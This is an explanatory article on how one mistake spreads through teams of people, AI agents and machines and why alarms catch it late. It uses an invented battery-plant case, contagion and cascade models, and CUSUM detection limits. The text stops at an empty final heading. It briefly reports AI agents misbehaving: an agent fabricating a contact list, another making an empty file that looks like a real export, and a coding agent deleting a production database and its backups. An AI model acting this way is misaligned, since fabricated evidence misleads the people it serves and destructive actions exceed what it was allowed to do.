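# How errors spread through networks of people, AI agents and machines, and why they are found late

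## How a mistaken judgment travels through people, AI agents and machines

Error propagation is the spread of a mistake from its source to other parts of a system that rely on the result. Computer engineers have worked on it since at least the 1980s, and safety researchers have studied it in power stations, hospitals and transport. It matters in a new way now that organisations hand chains of work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over several steps, using tools and acting on the results. Agents take instructions from people, pass work to one another and send settings to machines, so one wrong judgment can reach all three before anyone reviews it.

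### An invented example: the weld limit

The battery plant described here is fictional, but its physics and scale resemble those of the real industry. Each of its three production lines welds finished lithium-ion cells into 200 packs a day for electric cars. Welding heats the cells, so the plant limits how hot a cell beside a weld may get.

1. A test report gives the limit as 85 °C. An engineer misreads it and enters 95 °C in the plant's settings.
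2. An AI planning agent copies 95 °C into the instructions for all three lines.
3. Robots weld to the new limit. Their controllers shorten the cooling pause between welds, because the limit allows it, and the cells now peak at about 93 °C.
4. An AI inspector compares the finished parts with the same instructions. It rejects a few crooked welds and passes the rest, since 93 is below 95.
5. A manager sees a pass rate of 99% and keeps the lines running.
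6. Four months and 72,000 packs later, packs begin to fail in customers' cars.

Inside each cell, a thin protective film covers the negative electrode. *A Review of Gas-Sensitive Materials for Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Monitoring* puts the start of its breakdown at 70–90 °C, while *Cause and Mitigation of Lithium-Ion Battery Failure* gives a range of 80–120 °C, with the fastest breakdown at 100 °C. Neither range puts a sharp line between 85 and 95 °C, so cells heated ten degrees too far would probably be somewhat worse than they should be but still work on the day they leave the plant. This damage is harder to notice than a ruined cell, which would fail immediately.

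The long delay before the first failure is also realistic. *Perspective*, an article on battery production by Attia, Moch and Herring (2024), describes defects that are present from the start but give no electrical sign until they cause a failure. A weld on a tab (the metal strip that carries current out of a cell) can fail suddenly after long use. People also do little of the welding themselves. *Advanced lithium-ion battery process manufacturing equipment for gigafactories* describes tab welding as highly automated, with unresolved joining problems that can become safety concerns.

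A **node** is any person, AI agent or machine in the network that receives input, decides or acts, and passes something on. The engineer, the planning agent, each robot, the inspector and the manager are all nodes. The **seed error** is the first mistaken judgment, which leads to the later wrong steps. Here it is the misreading of the test report. The **failure** is the point at which the error does visible harm or produces a visibly wrong result. In the plant, this happens after four months. Until then the plant contains a **latent error**, which is an error that is already in the system but has not yet caused a failure.

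**Lineage** is a record of where each piece of information came from and what was built on it. With a full lineage, somebody could trace a line instruction back to the plant's settings, then to the engineer's entry, and finally to a test report that gives 85.

Very little else goes wrong. The planning agent copies accurately, the robots stay under their limit, and the inspector applies its instructions correctly. Reviewing each node's work separately would reveal one misreading in the first minute, followed by four months of good performance.

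### From one wrong entry to 72,000 packs

**Amplification** is growth in the number of decisions affected by a seed error, or in the harm it does. These measures can differ greatly, so a claim about how much an error grew means little without knowing which was counted. Counted in products, one wrong entry leads to three sets of instructions and then 72,000 packs. The harm depends on how many of those packs fail. For packs that are disabled by the failure of a single cell, Attia and colleagues give the formula R_pack = R_cell^n, where R is reliability and n is the number of cells in the pack. If each cell has a 99.99% chance of lasting, a pack of 100 cells has a 0.9999^100, or about 99%, chance. A defect that makes one cell in 10,000 fail therefore disables about one pack in 100, or roughly 700 of the 72,000.

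The numbers at real plants would be much larger than the invented ones. Attia and colleagues put the output of one large battery factory at six million cells a day, nearly 70 a second. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar problem in networks of AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, where errors that are acceptable in isolation could compound once agents depend on one another.

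As copies of the wrong limit accumulate, **repetition also starts to look like confirmation**. Within a day, the figure of 95 °C is in the plant's settings, three sets of line instructions and the inspector's checklist. A technician who doubted it and looked it up would find five matching entries, all copies of one misreading. The 99% pass rate doesn't confirm the limit either. It measures whether the parts match the instructions, so it would be just as high if the instructions were wrong in some other way. Engineers use the term **common-cause failure** when several safeguards fail together because they share a source, a method or a flaw. Such an error can be caught by checking against **ground truth**, meaning what is actually the case, established by a measurement that does not depend on the network's own records. The plant could, for example, heat a sample of cells to 95 °C and cut them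 open.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Other agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The mix of models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading, though this is a single anecdote with low stakes and older models.

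**Loss of the origin** is a separate problem. The planning agent writes "limit 95 °C" into the line instructions without recording that a person typed the number from a report. Nobody reading the instructions can then tell whether the limit was measured or mistyped. Reid and colleagues distinguish several ways the search for a cause can fail. The record may have gaps, as it does in the plant. It may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to pick out. Or there may be no decisive step because many individually reasonable actions together caused the harm, in which case even a perfect log would not identify a culprit. The search can also be long. In the 95 failed agent runs analysed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a median of five recorded hops separated the origin of the trouble from its symptom.

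**Late detection** is measured by the **detection delay**, which is the time, or the number of items produced, between a seed error and its discovery. The plant's delay is 120 days or 72,000 packs. The number of packs is more useful, because a plant running twice as fast would do twice the damage in the same 120 days. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds, so an alarm after one minute would have been too late to prevent the loss. The same study classed 152 of 695 cases as ones where nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people. This is not the share of all errors that go unnoticed, because researchers can classify only errors that have been discovered.

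### How people, AI agents and machines differ

An engineer who remembers that the last three products had limits around 80 °C may doubt a limit of 95 °C and go back to the report. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a human colleague might do a "sanity check" on such a number, while an AI agent typically accepts it as a premise for its own work. Much of the paper's case depends on this difference. In its invented example, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The paper calls the mistake that starts such a cascade a "seed error".

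But people also tire and defer. A reviewer who faces one approval request after another begins to approve by reflex. **Automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one could have known it was wrong, affects the manager who sees 99% on the screen. People also make plenty of seed errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete message logs of a team in which one scientist and several AI agents ran an X-ray instrument through three experiments. The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. An AI agent caught both of these. So AI agents, at least those of late 2026, do not accept everything they receive.

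AI agents reliably write well, whether or not they are right. A colleague who is unsure of a number may add a question mark or mumble, but an agent's instruction sheet looks the same whether the number in it is right or wrong. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes how a fluently presented wrong fact or unit mistake goes into later work without scrutiny, much as a subtle formula error in a spreadsheet affects every chart that follows. Training may make this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI output towards what looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive will resemble the ones people miss. This argument is about training incentives and does not by itself establish how many such errors there are.

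Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents are also easy to copy, which spreads the cost of training over millions of instances. Copying also spreads any flaw. If one tired engineer misreads a badly printed digit in a report, the engineer at the next desk may well read it correctly, but a thousand copies of one agent are likely to misread it in the same way. Mistakes that different nodes tend to make on the same cases are called **correlated errors**. Buying agents from several suppliers helps less than one might hope. In a test of more than 350 language models that Reid and colleagues cite in their 2026 framework, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

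Finally, machines carry out a wrong setting exactly. A welding robot wrongly set to 95 °C applies that setting to every part without judging whether it is right. This precision helps to hide the error, because every part comes out alike and no odd one draws an inspector's attention.

A machine may also carry out a different setting from the one people think they gave it. In one of the X-ray experiments, the team set the minimum step between measurements to 0.01 mm, and an AI agent confirmed the setting. The instrument kept measuring on a 0.05 mm grid because the program that chose the positions did not apply the new value properly. The agent was right about the setting, so the error could be found only by checking where the instrument had actually measured. The scientist noticed it in a plot of the measured positions, and another agent corrected the code.

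The same study gives some reason for optimism about mixed teams. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or fixing the error, and only 7–13% stayed with a single participant. A network that spreads errors can also expose them to someone who sees them differently. It is hard to say how far this applies to a factory, because Luthra and colleagues studied one scientist at one instrument, paying close attention during scarce and expensive hours, and could count from their logs only the errors that somebody corrected.

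### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms come from two traditions that do not quite agree. In computing, the standard reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error. If component B relies on component A, then A's failure is a fault for B. That fault can produce an error in B, which may cause B to fail, and B's failure is then a fault for the next component. The battery plant fits this scheme well, since the engineer's wrong number is an external fault for the planning agent. The paper calls a wrong parameter setting a configuration fault.

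They also explain why many errors have no serious consequences. A backup may absorb the error, the system may never use the wrong value, or something may overwrite it in time. If the engineer had reread the report the next morning and typed 85, the plant's cells would have overheated slightly for only one day.

The other tradition is the study of accidents. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist Reason (1990) separates active failures from latent ones. Active failures have an immediate bad effect and usually come from front-line staff such as pilots or control-room operators. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage can lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger. Reason compared them to "resident pathogens" in the body. The evidence included 387 root causes that an industry institute had identified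 in 1983 and 1984 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the rest lay in maintenance or in decisions by managers and organisations. Reason also argued that piling up safeguards makes a system opaque to the people who run it, and that cheap computing leaves operators "increasingly remote from the processes that they nominally govern", as the plant manager with a pass rate on a screen is.

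"Latent" has since gained a second meaning. AHRQ PSNet's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, gives the example of a hospital that uses several types of infusion pump. A mistake in programming a pump is the active failure, and the mix of pumps, which makes such mistakes more likely, is the latent error. In this sense, the plant's latent error might be a badly laid out test report. The narrower meaning is more practical for tracing how a mistake spreads, because a wrong value has a location and a date of entry. Avižienis and colleagues define the term more narrowly still, counting an error as latent only while nobody has detected it.

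Reason acknowledged that the pathogen idea would be of little value if people could identify latent failures only afterwards, in relation to one particular accident. In hindsight, nearly every disaster was preceded by a misread number or a bad decision, but many systems that never fail contain such errors too. The hard part is finding an error like the 95 before the packs fail.

Mathematical models can show how fast an error would spread and how late an alarm would come if the models' assumptions held. Controlled experiments can show whether people and AI agents behave as assumed when a researcher has planted an error and knows where it is. Logs of failed AI runs and accident investigations show errors that nobody planted, but only the ones somebody eventually found. Tests of monitoring show how many known errors a check catches, and how soon.

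## Mathematical models of how an error spreads and grows

### Branching

In the simplest model of a spreading error, each wrong item goes to b recipients, and each recipient catches the error with probability c. One wrong item then leads, on average, to b(1 − c) wrong items at the next stage. The error grows from stage to stage if this product exceeds 1 and dwindles if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same rule for infections, where the product is the number of people one patient infects.

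Suppose every wrong item goes to three recipients. If each recipient catches the error half the time, each wrong item leads to an average of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new wrong decisions, and after four stages one initial error has grown to 1.5^4, or about 5, wrong decisions at the last stage. If each recipient catches it 70% of the time, the average falls to 0.9, and the last stage has only about 0.66 wrong decisions. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 70% therefore cuts wrong decisions at the last stage by a factor of nearly eight. Over all four stages, the totals are about 12 and 3, roughly a fourfold difference.

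Chance causes outcomes to vary widely around these averages. With a catch rate of 70%, the error has died out completely by the fourth stage in about 70% of cases, and in the rest it has led to about two wrong decisions at that stage. With a catch rate of 50%, the error still dies out about 24% of the time, because its first few recipients happen to notice it. An organisation that has seen a handful of errors die out therefore can't conclude that its product is below 1.

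An error passed to b recipients at each step is contained only if each recipient catches it with a probability above 1 − 1/b. That threshold is 67% for three recipients, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. An AI agent can send its output to a hundred recipients as easily as to three, but adding recipients doesn't make each one more careful. Machines are the extreme case because they catch nothing. In the invented battery plant, each line's instructions led to 24,000 welded packs, so the product of b and the chance of missing the error was 24,000 at that step. More careful reading could have stopped the wrong limit only before it reached the robots.

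### Teams in which agents read one another

Branching models assume that every item has its own recipients and that nobody meets the same error twice. Teams of AI agents often break these assumptions because they share chats and pass drafts back and forth. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single false claim spreads through such a team as it works in rounds. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output asserts the claim or depends on it.

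The model has four ingredients. The probability that agent i holds the claim in round t is sᵢ(t). A matrix A records who reads whom, with aᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise. The adoption probability β is the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in one round. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a round, whether through forgetting, second thoughts or an outside check. The update rule is:

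sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers the case where agent i already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers the case where agent i did not hold the claim and adopts it from at least one of the agents it reads. The product ∏ is the probability that none of those agents passes the claim on.

While the claim is still rare, two simplifications do little harm. Almost every agent is free of the claim, so 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1, and the chance of at least one success is close to the sum of the separate chances. The rule then becomes linear:

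s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] · s(t)

Here s is the list of all the agents' probabilities, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves that list unchanged. In the long run, the probabilities in such a system grow or shrink by a constant factor each round, equal to (1 − δ) + βρ(A). The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, and it measures how strongly the connections feed an error back into the team. The factor exceeds 1 exactly when **βρ(A) > δ**.

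For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, since each agent reads four others. With invented values of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, βρ(A) is 0.4, twice the correction rate, and the error at first grows by 20% a round. In a team of two, ρ(A) is 1, and the error shrinks by 10% a round. The agents are equally careful in both teams and differ only in how many others they read.

Xie and colleagues also fitted the two rates to real runs, with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials for each layout. The values of ρ(A) below follow from the layouts.

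| Layout | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One hub exchanging messages with four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

In the chain, the error reached 92% of the agents even though the condition predicts no growth. Nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so ρ(A) is zero and βρ(A) is below δ. The condition describes the long run, when an error in a one-way chain does fade. But with a correction rate of 0.005, the first agent's probability of holding the error would take about 140 rounds to halve, while the error needs only four steps to reach the end.

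The same is true of every network without loops. The three-way branching above has a spectral radius of zero, although it turned one wrong decision into five. The battery plant's spectral radius is also zero, because the wrong limit never returned to an earlier node. For one-way flows like these, b(1 − c) is the better guide, while βρ(A) is useful where agents keep rereading one another's output. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

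The fitted curves follow the data closely, but this gives the model only limited support because the fit for each layout adjusts two numbers to match four points. The "error" in these runs was also a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the word. Agents have no reason to correct such a codeword, so the tiny values of δ are poor evidence of how often they correct real mistakes. β also varies from 0.37 to 0.92 between layouts, which suggests that a value measured in one team won't predict the spread in another. Separate runs on six agent frameworks used a plausible but outdated notice, so they are more relevant to real errors.

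### Repetition counted as evidence

In the model, each teammate who repeats the claim has a separate chance, β, of passing it on. With β = 0.37, an agent that hears the claim from four teammates has only a 16% chance (0.63^4) of resisting them all. That might be reasonable if the four had found the claim independently, but not if three of them copied it from the fourth, because the agent then has only one independent source.

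Suppose somebody thinks the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. Then a report arrives that is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds by 5, which makes them 5 to 10, a probability of 33%. The claim is still probably false.

Now the same report arrives three times, in a file, a chat message and a summary. A reader who takes these for independent reports multiplies the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which makes them 125 to 10, a probability of 93%. On the same assumptions, the technician in the battery plant who found five matching entries for 95 °C would reach 99.7%. Three independent reports would justify 93%, but they may look identical to three copies of one report, so the reader needs to know where each one came from to tell which calculation is right.

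Economists call the human version of this mistake persuasion bias. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, define it as people's failure to account for possible repetition in the information they receive. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. A careless colleague everybody reads can outweigh a careful one with a single reader, because the careless opinion reaches people by more routes and they count it again each time. In the model, people's opinions on many separate issues also converge towards a single left-right spectrum.

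Experiments support the basic idea. In tests described in the University of Surrey news release *Are we all being misled?*, participants consistently treated repeated numerical information as new. Who gains influence from the bias is less settled. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found that people in a laboratory network gained influence by listening to many others as well as by having many listeners. The researchers concluded that persuasion bias is an extreme case of a more general rule for updating beliefs.

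Engineers found the same problem in networks of sensors, where it is easier to define because every estimate comes with a stated uncertainty. Data that a sensor has sent out circulates back to it, and the sensor treats it as new. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) call this "rumor propagation" or "double counting" in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*. It is also called "data incest". *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) traces it to loops and uses restaurant reviews as an example. Somebody posts a review, others read it and post their own, and the first reviewer then reads those and takes them as independent support.

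Sensor engineers have a standard remedy called covariance intersection. Suppose two files each give a cell's peak temperature as 93 °C with a variance of 4, meaning a typical error of 2 °C. If the readings are independent, combining them halves the variance to 2 and cuts the typical error to 1.4 °C. If the second file is a copy of the first, the variance is still 4. Where nobody knows which is the case, *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives this rule for the combined variance P:

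1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1

When both variances are 4, the combined variance is 4 whatever ω is, so a second estimate of unknown origin adds no confidence. This is correct if the second estimate is a copy of the first, but too cautious if the two are independent. Funk and colleagues showed that engineers can recover some of the lost precision if they know which pieces of information are independent, so a record of where sensor data came from has measurable value.

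The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that sensors exchange only the new information in each measurement, where possible, instead of their full estimates. It also advises engineers to keep comparing the actual errors with the errors the estimates predict. Persistently larger errors probably mean that somebody has overlooked a shared source, a timing error or a badly modelled source of noise. AI agents mostly exchange sentences, which don't come with a variance, so the formula can't be applied to them directly. But an agent could pass on new evidence separately from conclusions it received from others.

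### Cascades among people who reason correctly

A group can settle on an error even if no one double counts information. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) distinguishes data incest, in which people mistake reused information for independent information, from herding, in which perfectly rational people can all end up making the same decision. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how herding can lead to the wrong decision.

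In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, and adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person receives a private signal that is correct with probability p. Each also sees what everyone before them chose, but not the signals those people received. Suppose p is 0.7 and adopting is in fact right.

1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person does the same if the signal agrees with the first person's choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second person tosses a coin.
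3. If the first two both rejected, the third rejects too, whatever their own signal. The two rejections make the odds about 3 to 1 against adopting. A favourable signal shifts the odds by only 7 to 3, which still leaves a 57% chance that rejecting is right.

The fourth person knows that the third would have rejected in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth therefore faces the same calculation as the third and rejects too, as does everyone after them. This is an informational cascade, in which each person does best by following the others and ignoring their own evidence.

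The first two people both reject with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 and both adopt with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore wrong with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. If people follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin when the evidence is balanced, this probability falls to 15.5%.

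One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time. Even a very long queue does only slightly better, because by the sixth person a cascade has begun in 99% of cases and later signals go unused. If just eleven people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who learns of this has reason to lean towards rejection, even if the second referee mostly followed the first. Something similar could happen when several reviewers sign off on a design in turn and each sees only the earlier signatures.

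Cascades are also fragile. They rest on little more than two people's evidence, so one public test result or one better-informed person can reverse them. Double counting makes an error much harder to correct. After ten identical choices, someone who reasons correctly still puts the odds at about 3 to 1, while someone who treats them as ten independent signals puts the odds at about 4,800 to 1. A single contrary test would hardly change that second estimate.

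Anderson and Holt tested the cascade model in a laboratory in 1997. They secretly picked one of two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse, so the mark on a single ball indicated the correct urn two times in three. Six participants took turns privately seeing one ball and then announcing a guess to the group, earning money if it was correct. A cascade formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn. In the rest of those rounds, somebody departed from the pattern the theory predicts. The experiment shows that people do set aside their own evidence to follow earlier guesses, but with only six people in each queue, it could not show how long a cascade would last.

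The remedy that follows from the model is to pass on evidence as well as verdicts. If everybody could see the earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary ones would change people's behaviour. The inspector in the battery plant passed on only a verdict, and a manager who had also seen the peak temperature of 93 °C could at least have compared it with the test report. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), notes that learning from others can also combine scattered information efficiently.

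### Approvals in series and in parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways an organisation can combine the judgments of two fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, the reviewers work in series and a project needs approval from both. In a polyarchy, they work in parallel, and one can approve a project that the other has rejected.

If p is the chance that one reviewer accepts an item, two reviewers in series accept it with probability p² and two in parallel with probability p(2 − p). Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good items and 20% of bad ones. In series, 4% of the bad items and 64% of the good ones get through. In parallel, 36% of the bad items and 96% of the good ones do. Series approval protects against accepting errors but rejects a lot of sound work.

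The two arrangements differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the better choice depends on whether the disputed items are worth accepting on average. In this example, the reviewers are as likely to disagree about a good item as a bad one. If accepting a bad item loses ten times as much as accepting a good one gains, requiring both approvals is better unless more than 10 in 11 items are good. At a plant where 95% of items are good, a second mandatory approval would lose more than it saved. That no longer holds when a bad item can start a fire, because the loss is then far more than ten times the gain.

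Sah and Stiglitz also let the reviewers choose how strict to be, and this weakens the protection. In series, the first reviewer knows that somebody will check again, and the second knows that somebody already has. Under their assumptions, both are less strict than reviewers in parallel would be. This is the most profitable choice in the model, because less strict reviewers also let more good items through, so the effect doesn't depend on laziness. If each reviewer's chance of passing a bad item rose from 20% to 40% for this reason, the pair would pass 16% of bad items, not the 4% a manager would expect from measuring one reviewer working alone and squaring the result. That is barely better than the 20% that one strict reviewer would pass.

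### What the models assume away

Most of these calculations assume that errors or signals are independent. The 4% above holds only if the two reviewers err independently, and a second reviewer who misses exactly the same items adds no protection. The cascade model assumes that each private signal is independent of the others, so pooling them would improve accuracy. If all the signals came from one misprinted test report, eleven people would do no better than one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, find that mistakes by AI agents that shop for people leave prices undistorted if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Many copies of one agent would probably not err independently.

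In these models, each recipient also catches the error with the same probability at every stage, and β and δ stay constant over the rounds. Real reviewers tire, and teams sometimes become suspicious all at once, after which a correction can spread as fast as the error did. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures such changes only indirectly. They also acknowledge that treating adoption as yes-or-no can miss an agent that half accepts a wrong premise, or a claim whose meaning drifts as agents restate it.

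Sah and Stiglitz weigh gains against losses, but the other models treat all wrong decisions as equally bad. In the battery plant, only about one pack in 100 would fail, so a model that counts packs overstates the visible harm about a hundredfold. A model of a chemical plant could understate the harm by as much, since one wrong valve setting may do more harm than a thousand wrong invoices.

The models also measure progress in stages, rounds or people in a queue rather than clock time, so a nine-second stage is equivalent to a four-month one. None includes an alarm that goes off some time after the seed error and lets people recall the work already built on it.

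## Mathematical models of why alarms come late and origins are lost

### How a running alarm works

A manager can learn very little from one bad pack, because even a healthy production line makes a few. A monitor has to decide whether bad packs have become more common. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that does this item by item and that factories still use. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues mention in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* that the chemical company DuPont has run more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day.

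A CUSUM is a running score. *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* (Mousavi and Reynolds) gives the version for items that are either good or defective. The user chooses a normal defect rate, p₀, and a higher rate worth detecting, p₁.

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each defective item adds ln(p₁/p₀).
3. Each good item adds ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], which is a small negative number.
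4. If the score would fall below zero, it stays at zero.
5. When the score reaches a threshold h, the alarm sounds.

With p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 2%, a defective item adds 0.693 to the score and a good one subtracts 0.010, so about 68 good items cancel one defective one. On a normal line, one item in 100 is defective on average, and the score keeps falling back to zero. If the defect rate doubles to one in 50, the score climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good items would push the score far below zero, and later defects would have to make up that deficit before the alarm could sound.

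Saccucci and colleagues analyse a CUSUM, a running total that raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, for a production line with 1% defects. It is tuned to catch a rise to 2.5%. After rescaling, each good item subtracts 1 from the total, each defective item adds 60, and the threshold is 320. Six defects within 46 consecutive items are enough to trigger the alarm. If the defect rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once every 29,249 items.

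This figure holds only if defects arrive independently. Real defects often don't, because a worn tool or a confused AI agent tends to produce several in a row. Mousavi and Reynolds found that, with the overall defect rate still at 1%, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring items cuts the average run between false alarms to 12,661 items, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to 2,271. The staff would then face thirteen times as many false alarms as they had planned for. They could raise the threshold, but that makes the alarm slower.

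### The limit on its speed

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden found a limit on how fast any such alarm can be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review this work. Let γ be the average number of items between false alarms. When γ is large, the worst-case average delay of any alarm is at least about

ln(γ)/D

and Page's CUSUM comes close to this limit. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), later work showed that no other rule beats the CUSUM on Lorden's measure for any γ above 1.

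D measures how different the data look after the error. It is the average amount that one item adds to the score once the change has happened (before any reset to zero):

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the limit in terms of evidence. Each item supplies D units of evidence on average, and a detector that should go γ items without a false alarm needs ln(γ) units before it sounds.

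Suppose a plant accepts one false alarm in 10,000 inspected items, so ln(γ) is 9.21, and its normal defect rate is 1%.

| Defect rate after the error | D per item | Delay by ln(γ)/D | Closer estimate for a well-tuned CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 items | 670 items |
| 10% | 0.144 | 64 items | 40 items |

The last two columns differ because Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. A threshold of 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 items between false alarms, but with the alarm tuned to 2%, the actual average would be about four million. A threshold little more than a third as high is enough to average 10,000, so the real delay is shorter. The formula is still a good guide to what shortens the delay. Because it uses the logarithm of γ, accepting a hundred times as many false alarms only halves the predicted delay (ln 100 is half of ln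 10,000). Doubling D also halves it, and a plant can often do that just by measuring something more informative.

All these delays are measured in inspected items. If the plant inspects only one pack in 100, it makes a hundred times as many packs before the alarm. For a doubling of the defect rate, that is 235,000 packs by Lorden's formula or about 67,000 by the closer estimate. For a rise to 10%, it is 6,400 or about 4,000. The invented battery plant makes 600 packs a day, so by the closer estimate even a well-tuned alarm would take about 112 days to detect a doubling, nearly the whole four months that the wrong weld limit went unnoticed. It would detect a rise to 10% in about a week.

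Real alarms can be much slower than the limit. Itkin tested detectors that monitor an AI model's text for the start of a hallucination, a made-up passage. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the limit was a delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Since hallucinations lasted about 11 tokens on average, many were probably over before the alarm. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's scoring, which extracted only about 22% of the evidence in the measured features.

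### When the inspector uses the same wrong standard

In both rows of the table, the error raises the recorded defect rate. At the battery plant it doesn't. The inspector rejected about 1% of packs for crooked welds before the engineer misread the limit, and it rejects about 1% afterwards, because 93 °C is a pass when the checklist gives 95 °C. Setting p₁ equal to p₀ in the formula turns both logarithms into ln(1), which is zero. **D is then zero, and no amount of inspection will ever reveal the error.**

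An alarm tuned to 2% would still sometimes go off by chance. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 packs, the plant would have had about seven while it made the 72,000 packs, none related to the weld limit. Someone would have investigated each one, found a few crooked welds and restarted the line, perhaps trusting the inspection more than before.

Better analysis of the inspector's log would not help either, because of a basic result of information theory called the data processing inequality. If a quantity Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000, *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*). If the log of passes and rejects contains no trace of the wrong limit, then neither does a dashboard, a monthly summary or an AI review that draws only on that log.

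The evidence was available one step earlier, in the temperature readings that the inspector reduced, one by one, to "below 95, pass". Suppose that the cells had peaked at 83 °C before the misreading and at 93 °C after it, and that readings had a standard deviation of 2 °C. When the average of normally distributed readings shifts, D is the square of the shift divided by twice the variance, which here is 100/8 = 12.5. That is more than the 9.21 units needed, so a single reading would give a good alarm enough evidence.

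An alarm on the temperatures would still need a baseline from before the error. Mousavi and Reynolds assume that engineers estimate the normal rate from an initial stretch of production. If a new line had the wrong limit from its first day, that stretch would already contain the error, so 93 °C would count as normal and D would be zero again. Only a comparison with something outside the network's own records, such as the test report or a cut-open cell, could reveal the problem, and the plant got its first such comparison when customers' cars stopped.

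### Why a second check adds less than expected

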